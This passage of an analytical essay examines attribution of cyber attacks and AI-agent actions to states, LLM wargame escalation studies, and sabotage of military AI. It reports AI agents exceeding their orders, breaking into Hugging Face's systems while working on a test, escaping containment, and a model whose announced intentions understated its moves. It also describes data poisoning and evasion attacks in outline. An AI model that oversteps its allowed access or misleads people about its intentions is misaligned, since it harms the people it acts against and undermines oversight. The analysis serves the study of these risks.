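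CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn presented itself during the war in Ukraine as a group of patriotic Russian hackers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian woman accused of working for the group, and alleged that the GRU had founded, funded and directed it. The group had claimed attacks on Ukraine and its supporters. Prosecutors said it had damaged the controls of American public water systems, spilling hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water, and had attacked a meat processing plant in Los Angeles. Dubranova pleaded not guilty.

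According to prosecutors, someone using a name associated with at least one GRU officer told the group's leaders what kinds of victims to attack, and his organisation paid for some of the services they used. If that is true, it partly answers the question of who authorised the attacks, which is unusual, because it links the group to a particular service and to an officer who gave it directions. It doesn't show whether his superiors approved attacks on American water systems, or whether he chose the particular towns himself. Instructions about kinds of victims, much like a mission order, leave many decisions to the people who carry them out.

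A second indictment concerned NoName057(16), another pro-Russian group, which floods websites with traffic. It alleged that the group's members included employees of an organisation created in 2018 by order of the Russian president. That is a formal link to the president, but it does not show that he ordered any attacks.

Egloff and Smeets use a ten-step scale of state responsibility that Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, proposed for cases like these. It runs from attacks that a state forbids and tries to stop, through attacks that it ignores, encourages or orders, to attacks that its own forces carry out with outside groups. One step covers attacks by parts of a government's cyber forces that are out of control. By the Justice Department's account, CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn belongs well towards the end of the scale where state responsibility is greatest. Healey wanted governments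 to spend less effort on tracing machines and more on establishing responsibility. That seems right for front groups, because tracing their machines may lead only to a teenager.

Investigators can also wrongly conclude that a state is behind a group. Rid and Buchanan imagine that the hackers who claimed a 2012 attack on Saudi Aramco turn out to be Shia activists inside Saudi Arabia. Saudi investigators might then assume, without enough evidence, that Iran had sent them. The American programme of August 2026 against foreign criminal groups presumes that they are independent, so it risks the opposite error of overlooking a state's involvement. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, quotes Nick Carr of Microsoft's threat intelligence centre, who warned that few organisations can repeatedly get attribution right in criminal cases.

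### Evidence of who gave the order

A government may start out thinking that the capital and a local commander are equally likely to have ordered an attack. To be 95 percent sure that the capital ordered it, the government needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if the capital gave the order as if the commander did, and few technical clues are nearly that strong.

Rid and Buchanan mention some clues to who ordered an attack. Richard Clarke, the former White House official, thought Stuxnet felt like something Washington lawyers had controlled, because it checked its target carefully to limit the damage elsewhere. A slow shutdown after exposure may mean that a large bureaucracy had to approve it, whereas the operators of Careto, a Spanish-language spying operation, dismantled it within an hour. These clues suggest what kind of organisation was behind an attack, but brigades have lawyers too,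 and a careful commander might build in the same checks. If a sign of legal review were twice as likely when the capital gave the order as when it didn't, finding one would raise the estimated probability that the capital gave the order from 50 to 67 percent.

Timing can reveal more about who ordered an attack when it matches a decision that only the leadership could make. A local commander can time a power cut to his own missiles, but he can't time it to an invasion unless someone tells him the date. The attack on Viasat coincided with the start of an invasion that President Putin ordered, and it disabled modems across much of Europe. A junior officer is very unlikely to have done this on his own initiative. This is an inference from the circumstances, and it doesn't show whether Putin approved the attack itself or only a general plan that included cyber operations.

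The pattern of attacks could similarly help show who ordered them. If substations fail at the same moment in areas under three different commanders, the order probably came from someone above all three. If they fail in only one area, the order may have come from that area's commander or from leaders in the capital who wanted an attack only there.

The strongest evidence is a record of the decision, such as an intercepted order, a captured document or testimony from someone who was present. Even that can mislead. An opponent can plant a false message, and in Lin's example of the Russian officer's dinner with a crime boss, a perfect recording would contain no mention of computers. If the commander had delegated authority, the record may consist of a general instruction from months earlier and the commander's interpretation of it. Both the capital and the commander would then have some responsibility,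 and a more complete intercept wouldn't show how much each had.

The attacking government's later behaviour is easier to observe. It may claim the attack, promote the commander or put him on trial. Neither approval nor punishment is conclusive, because leaders can approve of an attack they did not order, or punish a subordinate to hide that they ordered it. These signs also tend to appear weeks later, while leaders whose early-warning site has stopped transmitting have only minutes to decide how to respond.

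In those minutes they could still call the other capital and ask it to restore the power. If the breaker closed soon afterwards, that would not by itself show that the other side's leaders can reach the people who opened it, because the task force meant to close it after twenty minutes anyway.

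## Attribution when an AI system took the action

Suppose the opponent's leaders call, and the official who answers says that nobody ordered an attack on their early-warning site. He says his government had approved a twenty-minute power cut to a coastal radar, but an AI agent in the substation's network found that the breaker did not respond, moved on to the control centre and switched off the whole district. He may be telling the truth, but he would probably say the same if his president had approved the attack a week earlier.

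The leaders already had to identify the machines, the organisation and the authority behind the attack. If an AI agent took the action, they must also determine whether anyone intended it, because an agent can do something that neither its operator nor the president had in mind. The question seldom arises with human operators, since someone who opens a breaker nearly always means to, with or without permission.

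The government may have intended the outage at the site, or the outage may have surprised everyone in the government. The government may also have approved the power cut after its own engineers warned that the agent could go further. Or a third state may have tampered with the agent.

### Two civilian cases from 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents, which it had been testing, were the likely source, and it said so publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI found out when its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

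Notification took much longer in the other case. An agent entered an Australian government portal on 18 June, and the government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September. The dates alone don't show how much of the delay was in noticing the entry and how much was in telling the government.

In most of the older literature on attribution, the attacker knows what it has done. OpenAI apparently did not know what it had done for at least four days after its victim went public. A government in the same position might deny an attack in good faith and then have to correct itself, and an opponent would see the correction as an admission that the denial had been a lie.

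Intention was fairly easy to establish in the Hugging Face case. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said its models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve a test, and a Hugging Face employee who helped write the victim's report reached a similar view. OpenAI let two outside research groups examine the incident, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

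In a military case, an armed force that released an agent into a foreign network would know the agent was there, so it might trace an unexpected blackout to its own operation in minutes. But it would have strong reasons to keep quiet, because an admission would reveal which networks it had entered and with what tools, possibly while other teams were still using them. Hugging Face had no reason to think that OpenAI wished it harm, but the opponent on the coast has reason to suspect hostile intent because enemy helicopters are approaching. Leaders who fear a nuclear strike also can't wait four days for an answer, even though that is quick for an investigation.

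### The Anthropic espionage case

By contrast, somebody clearly intended the intrusions in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, and the doubt is about who. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and, about two months later, said with high confidence that the group behind it was sponsored by the Chinese state.

The attackers were Anthropic's customers, so the company could see their accounts and the instructions they gave the model. This is better evidence of intention than a victim normally has. Security researchers complained that the company's report gave no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other investigators could compare with their own records. The report also didn't explain what linked the accounts to the Chinese state. Some suspected that the company was advertising how capable its model was. None of this shows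 that the attribution was wrong, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

Most military cases would also lack this kind of evidence, because a force that runs a model on its own computers has no outside supplier monitoring the instructions it gives the model. Investigators who recognise the model from its behaviour can identify its developer but not its user, since anyone may have rented or downloaded it.

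AI also weakens some of the older clues to who attacked. An agent can work at any hour, so the timing of its activity reveals little about where its operators live. The difficulty of an attack narrows the list of suspects less than it used to if novices with AI agents can do what only a few states could do before. Investigators can still use intercepted messages, human sources and evidence of who gained from the attack. Governments will probably rely more on these kinds of evidence, which are also the hardest to publish.

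### What the law says

Lawyers usually start with the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat most of these articles as binding custom, although the articles are not a treaty.

Under the articles, a state is responsible for what its organs do in their official capacity. Its armed forces are an organ, and the state is responsible for their conduct even when their members exceed their authority or disobey orders. The articles don't mention AI, but an AI agent's act in this setting is attributed to the state whether one compares the agent to a shell that went astray or to a soldier who went too far.

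The conduct of private parties is harder to attribute to a state. A state is responsible for their conduct if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and courts have applied this test strictly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. But it did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, because there was no proof that Washington had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

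Suppose a state hires a company to cut power to a radar, and the company's AI agent blacks out the whole district. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, the state's responsibility for such unauthorised conduct depends on whether it was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. The blackout looks incidental, so the state would probably be responsible. If the agent then encrypted a hospital's billing records for no reason anyone could find, the state would have a better case for denying responsibility for that act.

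By the same rules, the intrusion into Hugging Face was not an act of the United States, because a private company was running its own test. A government may still breach a separate duty if it knowingly lets others use its territory to harm another state. Whether it has done so depends on what it knew, and companies don't always inform the government.

A malfunction is a weak excuse for the state itself. The articles do not generally require that a state intended the harm, although particular rules of international law may. The nearest defence is force majeure, which applies when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event makes it materially impossible for a state to comply. The standard example is a storm that blows a military aircraft across a border. The defence fails if the state helped to cause the situation or had accepted the risk. Four leading AI developers disclosed in the summer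 of 2026 that their agents had escaped containment, so a force could hardly claim afterwards that it was unforeseeable for an agent to exceed its orders.

Intention may matter more for what the victim can lawfully do in response. A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack. In a 2003 case about attacks on shipping in the Persian Gulf, the International Court of Justice considered whether someone had laid a mine with the specific intention of harming American vessels. Lawyers disagree about how far that reasoning extends. On one reading, if the state that released the agent did not intend the blackout, it owes compensation, but the victim has no right to bomb it. The question matters most in peacetime, since states already at war are using force against each other anyway.

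### Would an opponent believe it?

India had to offer such an excuse in March 2022, when an unarmed Indian missile landed in Pakistan. Two days later India blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Pakistan found the explanation inadequate and asked for a joint investigation, which India did not grant. In August India dismissed three air force officers and said they had departed from standard procedures, so the first explanation was at best incomplete.

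Pakistan did not retaliate. The missile had killed nobody, and the two countries were not in a crisis at the time. A government can hold back without believing the excuse if the damage is small enough. This offers some reassurance if a village loses its street lights, but not if an early-warning site is affected.

Surveys offer little help so far. Kreps and Schneider varied the weapon, and Shandler and his colleagues compared deadly attacks with harmless ones, but neither team told respondents that a machine had acted by mistake. Researchers could describe the same blackout to everyone and vary the explanation: none, a commander who disobeyed, or an AI agent that malfunctioned. If the excuse reduced support for airstrikes from 42 to 32 percent, a survey with about 360 people per version would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. Surveying officials would be more useful but harder.

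A calculation with invented figures shows why the excuse is weak by itself. Before the telephone call, the opponent's leaders put the chance of an accident at 20 percent. They expect a government to plead malfunction after 90 percent of real accidents, but also after 60 percent of deliberate attacks, since the lie costs little. The plea then raises their estimate only slightly:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

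Now suppose governments can also open the agent's records to neutral inspectors. Half of those that had a real accident would do so, but only 5 percent of those that attacked on purpose.

| What the accused government does | After a real accident | After a deliberate attack | Estimated chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleads malfunction, where inspection is impossible | 90% | 60% | 27% |
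| Pleads malfunction and opens its records | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| Pleads malfunction and refuses inspection | 40% | 55% | 15% |

Opening the records helps a great deal because a guilty government would seldom risk it. But once inspection is possible, an honest government that claims a malfunction and keeps its records closed to protect its secrets makes the leaders slightly more suspicious than they were before the call. Their estimate of the chance of a malfunction falls from 20 to 15 percent. Even if open records raise that estimate to 71 percent, this may not reassure leaders who see a 29 percent chance that a nuclear war is starting.

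### Sabotage that looks like error

The accused government may not know whether its own AI system malfunctioned or was attacked. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study by RAND's European branch for the British foreign ministry, examines attacks that disrupt or manipulate military AI systems. The project summary, *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, analyses five scenarios and concludes that the difficulty of telling an ordinary malfunction from a deliberate attack can lead to miscalculation and mistrust. It also warns that non-state groups can mount such attacks, which adds to the possible suspects, and that an attack on a conventional command system could accidentally reach a nuclear one where the two are entangled.

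*Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) explains two of the techniques. In data poisoning, an attacker alters a model's training data so that it learns a wrong pattern. In evasion, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters its input, for example by changing drone images so that the model identifies a missile launcher as something else.

AI models make mistakes even without sabotage, so a saboteur can try to cause one that the model might have made anyway. Running the model again on the same data may reproduce the error without showing its cause. If the saboteur poisoned the training data, the tampering may have happened months earlier, in data that nobody kept.

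An attacker can mislead an AI system without touching the model or its training. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* points out that decision-support systems work better with more data, which encourages armed forces to combine secret intelligence with commercial and public sources that an enemy can corrupt. American forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system misled analysts about the ship's cargo, and forged shipping documents might have the same effect.

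In the coastal example, a third state that wanted the two sides to fight could alter the electricity company's wiring diagrams before the task force stole them. The agent would then black out the early-warning site while the agent's operators believed it was switching off a harmless line. Their government would truthfully say that it had not intended the result, and might blame its own software because it had found no trace of the forgery. The opponent could easily disbelieve both explanations. A state that could prove such sabotage would have a better claim to force majeure than one whose agent went wrong on its own, but the claim would still not be strong if the state had failed to check the diagrams.

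The RAND study analyzes scenarios, so it can't show how often sabotage is mistaken for error. It recommends an after-action review of every significant incident to look for the cause, which could start to provide that evidence. Until governments hold these reviews routinely, they will probably record some successful sabotage as error.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A log of the agent's actions is useful evidence only if the owner can't change it after the event. In a tamper-evident log, software computes a short numerical fingerprint of each entry together with the fingerprint before it:

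fingerprint of entry 5 = H(entry 5, fingerprint of entry 4)

H is a function whose output, the fingerprint, changes completely if a single character of the input changes. Anyone who alters entry 5 therefore changes its fingerprint and every later one. The owner could still alter an entry and recompute the whole chain, so it has to deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider at regular intervals. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents, so a neutral country could hold one from every hour of the war without learning anything about the operations.

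After the blackout, the task force's government could release the entries from 02:10 to 02:15, and the neutral country could confirm that they match the deposited fingerprints. The entries might show an order to open one breaker, a failed command and the agent's move to the control centre. This would be decent evidence that the agent's order did not mention the early-warning site.

A deposited fingerprint can show that a log entry has not changed since the deposit, but not that the entry was true when someone wrote it. A dishonest government could keep a clean log for one agent and run another without any log, or a commander could give the real instruction by telephone. Poisoned training data would not appear in the log either, unless the force had also deposited fingerprints of the data. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?* says that armed forces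 increasingly depend on commercial cloud services, satellites and cables, which complicates attribution and accountability. Some of the evidence may therefore belong to a company that does not want to be involved.

Still, faking a full and consistent record in advance is more work than lying afterwards, so logs do make it harder to falsely claim a malfunction. Their main weakness in a crisis is that they take time to check. Inspectors might need weeks, and an honest government could not offer them access within the first half hour unless the two sides had agreed on the arrangements beforehand.

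### Telling the opponent first

A government that learns what its agent has done can tell the opponent before the opponent finds out. This is more believable than an explanation given after discovery, because a government that intended the action would usually wait to see whether anyone noticed. The government could also offer practical help, such as how to restore the power and remove the agent from the network. Its access to the network is of little further use by then, so it loses less than it seems to by giving that up, although the opponent may learn enough to find other intrusions.

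A 1971 nuclear agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a precedent. It required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side whose weapon was involved also had to do its best to make it harmless. A comparable rule for AI agents would need a threshold for reporting, since agents on military networks may well misbehave every day.

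### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026, the United States and China promised a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and another round of talks in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House statement uses the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing's uses "AI".

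The channel had made little visible progress two months later. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as a direct way for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of talks would be on 27 November. No public report shows that either side has used the channel.

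The AI channel may also be run by the wrong officials for handling a military accident. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first talks, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places within consultations on the economy and trade. The two armed forces have their own crisis-communication group, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Neither government has said whether the AI channel covers military agents or whether an officer on night duty could use it.

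A government can report an AI incident through a channel only if it knows about the incident. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. China has more power over its companies but divides their supervision among several agencies. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington might learn of it from Beijing. This is less of a problem for military agents, because their operators report up a chain of command.

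Governments also cut such links when relations are bad. China suspended talks with the United States on safety at sea in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the talks resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in the title of *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Regular talks begun in calm months would help, but officials may suspend them in the same week that the early-warning site goes offline.

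Trump and Xi Jinping went a little further when they met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

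If two governments agree that a person must approve any major attack, and both take the agreement seriously, a claim of malfunction will be harder to accept. A state that blamed its AI agent for a major attack would be admitting that it had broken the agreement. An opponent who trusted the agreement would conclude that a person had approved the attack, even if nobody had.

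## Do language models escalate more than people?

Even if a person approves every major attack, a language model may have shaped what that person reads first. If the model ranks violent options higher than a human staff would, the task force commander starts from a more dangerous list. Since 2024 researchers have tested for this mainly by having models play wargames. Several games ended in simulated nuclear war, but people did not play most of the games, so there are no human results to compare with the models'.

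### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warned governments to be cautious about using language models in military and foreign policy decisions. In each simulation, one model played eight invented countries at once for 14 simulated days. The model chose each country's actions from a list of 27, which ranged from peace negotiations to a nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter (2025) later reused the design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They report that the original experiment used five models and three starting scenarios (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyber attack), with ten runs of each simulation.

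All the models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and sometimes as far as nuclear weapons, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. A version of GPT-4 that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the most violent and least predictable. RLHF is a stage of training that rewards a model for giving the kind of answers human raters prefer.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added human players. In its wargame, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, responded to a crisis in the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and a swarm of Chinese militia boats. The teams made two moves and could choose among 21 actions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then each simulated whole teams playing the same game, 80 times for each set of instructions.

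GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. These counts probably overstate the agreement, because a comparison with only 48 human teams could easily miss a moderate difference. Some of the differences found were toward restraint and others toward escalation. In the first move, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let a new AI weapon do its own targeting.

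The simulated teams also failed to reproduce how human players differ and disagree. When Lamparth and colleagues told the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", the teams' choices did not differ significantly. The simulated players agreed with one another far too easily, so a commander who asked such a model to play out a staff discussion would lose the arguments that make the discussion useful.

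This experiment has the best human comparison of any study here, but the models had to imitate a team of people rather than give their own advice. Developers have since replaced every model in both experiments, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

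The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1000, with a limited nuclear strike on a military target at 450, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions.

Payne's best-known result is that 95 percent of the games, 20 of 21, saw tactical nuclear use. A game counts if either side took an action worth 450 or more at least once. The share of individual moves at that level was much lower, between 4 and 11 percent. With two players per game, the 329 turns produced 658 moves. Payne lists 28 moves at 450 or above that were followed by another turn, and the final turns of the 21 games could add at most 42 more.

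Some of those moves were also threats. One action above 450 is to target the enemy's cities and demand surrender, and another is to prepare a strategic strike as a last warning. Payne mentions three cases in which a state made such a strategic threat before the fighting had turned nuclear, though those games may have turned nuclear later. Accidents could also raise the count. The program replaced between 5 and 15 percent of moves at the nuclear level, including mere signals, with an action one to three steps higher, so a nuclear threat could become a nuclear strike that no model had chosen. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games.

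Even with these qualifications, the models used nuclear weapons readily. Claude crossed the 450 line in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. In one of those cases, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical strikes that it called "strictly limited" to military targets. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions.

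The results on deadlines are the most relevant to an integrated force. GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 line in one of its six appearances in open-ended games and in all eight of its appearances in games with a fixed final turn. The helicopter flight also has a deadline, so a model that seems cautious when a staff tests it without one might recommend the missile at 01:50. Payne warns that he did not vary the deadline by itself. The scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening, and players in one were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action".

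Claude's announcements in particular were a poor guide to its moves. It did what it had announced in 84 percent of its low-level moves, but went further than it had announced in 70 percent of its middle-level moves and 60 percent of its highest ones. The opposing models could see this record but did not adjust to it. The game allowed bluffing, so Claude was not disobeying, but an opponent who relied on such announcements in a crisis would have been badly misled.

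The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and the side that gained enough territory won. After every turn, the models could see which actions had worked. People might also have used nuclear weapons under these rules, but none played. Nuclear use was much rarer in the crisis game with 580 human players, but that game had different rules and scenarios, so the difference can't be attributed to the models alone.

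### One decision at a time

Research groups at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI asked models for single decisions instead. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a nuclear-armed state could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 questions by changing which country faced the decision and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They asked eight American and Chinese models each question five times, shuffling the options every time, and collected about 380,000 answers.

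No model chose nuclear use in as many as 2 percent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common, at between 8 and 22 percent depending on the model. This looks like a flat contradiction of Payne, but much of the gap comes from counting decisions in one study and games in the other. Suppose each player in Payne's games had chosen a nuclear strike in 2 percent of its moves, independently each time. The average game had about 31 moves, so the chance of at least one strike would have been:

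1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

Nearly half the games would then have turned nuclear. For 95 percent of them to do so, the rate per move would have to be about 9 percent. That is still several times the benchmark's rate, perhaps because a game lets pressure build over many turns, and perhaps because Payne's rules rewarded force.

The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs of an escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked the same question twice might well get a nuclear threat once and a milder answer the other time, and nothing on the screen would suggest that the first answer was a fluke.

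The country a model advised affected its answers more than the added pressure did. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States. Elbaum and Panter mention an earlier benchmark, with older models and broader foreign policy questions, in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. A finding about how models treat one country may therefore not hold for other models or questions. Jensen and colleagues don't call these differences bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. They also have no human answers to the same questions.

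### Games in which the models held back

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe three versions of a crisis over a disputed border between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. AI players represented both states and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson expected escalation but did not see it at first.

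In the first version, each side set its own goals, and there were some nuclear demonstrations but no war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

They ran each version only a few times, as they acknowledge, and their article doesn't say whether Red kept its new weapons in the third version. If it did, the result might come from the goal and the weapons together. But the pattern fits an odd result from the Taiwan Strait experiment. Lamparth and colleagues ran their simulations with and without the president's three priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. Listing these goals in the briefing made the models more aggressive, even though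 one of the goals was restraint. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese boats more often, and the two newer models were less inclined to hold fire.

In a 2024 exercise at George Mason University, the AI team was more cautious than the human team, including in its use of offensive cyber operations. This is only one exercise, but it contradicts the idea that models always escalate more than people.

Elbaum and Panter tried to make a model more cautious. They ran the neutral opening of the eight-country game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored every action from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for a nuclear attack. They did ten runs for each change they tested.

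| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Less randomness in the model's answers | 3.96 | 38% |
| Almost no randomness | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model first writes down how to balance goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model first writes down ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation, by contrast, lowered the score by only 8 percent. There were no nuclear actions with the de-escalation instruction, compared with about six across the ten runs without any changes, though most of those six could have come from a single run.

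A headquarters could easily adopt these measures immediately. But reducing randomness may not be safe with every model, because it makes a model repeat its most likely answer. That helps if violent answers are rare, but a model that recommends the missile in 60 percent of its answers would recommend it nearly every time. In the benchmark, Gemini gave the most consistent escalation answers and also chose nuclear use most often. Elbaum and Panter also had no way to measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in would have scored well.

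### The model, its training text or the game

Payne looks for the cause mainly in the models themselves. He suspects that RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that holds until defeat is close, and notes that even then it tried to limit its targets. The best evidence that the model matters is that models behave differently in the same situation. In one of Payne's scenarios, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the benchmark, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly on escalation.

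Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, look instead for an explanation in the models' training text. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or stop a nuclear war once it has begun. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts only in private, so those doubts don't appear in training text. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about restraint, partly so that future models can be trained on it.

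*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) offers some indirect support for the idea that training text influences how readily models escalate. Touchent gave nine models the same decision in the same game and changed only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may well be less favourable to their use, but nobody has shown that this is the reason. The early GPT-4 version also fits the explanation, since it had learned from text without later correction by human raters and was the most violent of its group.

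However, training text can't easily explain why the big models differ so much, since they were presumably trained on most of the same strategic classics. It also can't explain why League and Dawson's players changed their behaviour between versions of the game.

League and Dawson suspect that models escalate because of the game itself, especially the goals it sets. In Payne's scenarios, players were told that backing down would lose them allies, or that defeat would end their government. Touchent's game rewarded escalation more directly, since only one side had nuclear weapons and launching them won the game. Several of the nine models refused to answer when researchers asked them directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

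The options a model is given may affect its choices less than its goals do. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with an extra option, "None of the above", which let the model propose its own. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 others. In 28 of these 40 cases, at least one of two expert reviewers thought the proposal came closest to what the model had usually chosen before. Of the remaining 12, eight were milder and four more forceful. A fixed list therefore seems to push models slightly towards force, at least in single decisions, and the effect could be bigger over a long game.

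These explanations can all be partly right. GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines suggests that whether a model escalates depends on the situation, and the contrast between models suggests that some escalate under much less pressure than others.

### Why a thousand runs cannot reveal a bias

A model can play hundreds of games in a few hours, but more runs do not remove a bias that affects every run. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher who weighs the same steak a hundred times with his thumb on the scale and gets a very precise weight that is still wrong.

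Suppose a model recommends an attack in 20 percent of crises like the one on the coast, and experienced officers would do so in 10 percent. After a thousand runs, researchers would know the model's rate to within about 2.5 points either way. But every run has the same bias, so researchers couldn't learn the officers' rate from those results and would have to ask the officers. Comparing the model with other models is a weaker check, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

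Repeated runs are good for comparisons within one model. A thousand games with a set goal and a thousand without one could show how much the goal affects that model's behavior, provided any bias is roughly the same in both sets and so largely cancels out.

Human players are not a perfect standard either. League and Dawson note that games make people keener to act than they would be in reality. Models may also follow the historical record instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the war. A model advising the task force might base its advice on a famous air campaign that has little to do with this coast.

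### What the models did with cyber operations

The experiments provide little evidence about the choice between a cyber operation and a conventional strike. Payne's list of 30 actions includes sanctions, border raids and nuclear tests, but no cyber operation. The benchmark's five options don't include one either. League and Dawson's players could propose a cyber intrusion, but the article doesn't report whether any did. One of the three openings in the eight-country game was a cyber attack, but Elbaum and Panter say the original study mostly analysed the neutral opening, and they used only that one.

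The Taiwan Strait game included cyber operations among its options. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose them more often than GPT-3.5, which was more likely to fire at the boats. That could mean the newer models used cyber operations as a milder substitute, much as people seemed to do in the 2019 crisis survey. But the two models also chose more intelligence gathering, and the experiment did not test whether one choice replaced another. This result and the caution of the AI team at George Mason are a small hint that models don't treat cyber operations as a first step into violence.

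The models in these studies played heads of state, whole countries or imaginary teams, or answered multiple-choice questions. None of the researchers put one into a working military staff, where it would receive classified reports and the staff's own instructions, and officers would argue with its answers. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model set up this way may behave differently from the plain version they tested.

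### An experiment that would separate the explanations

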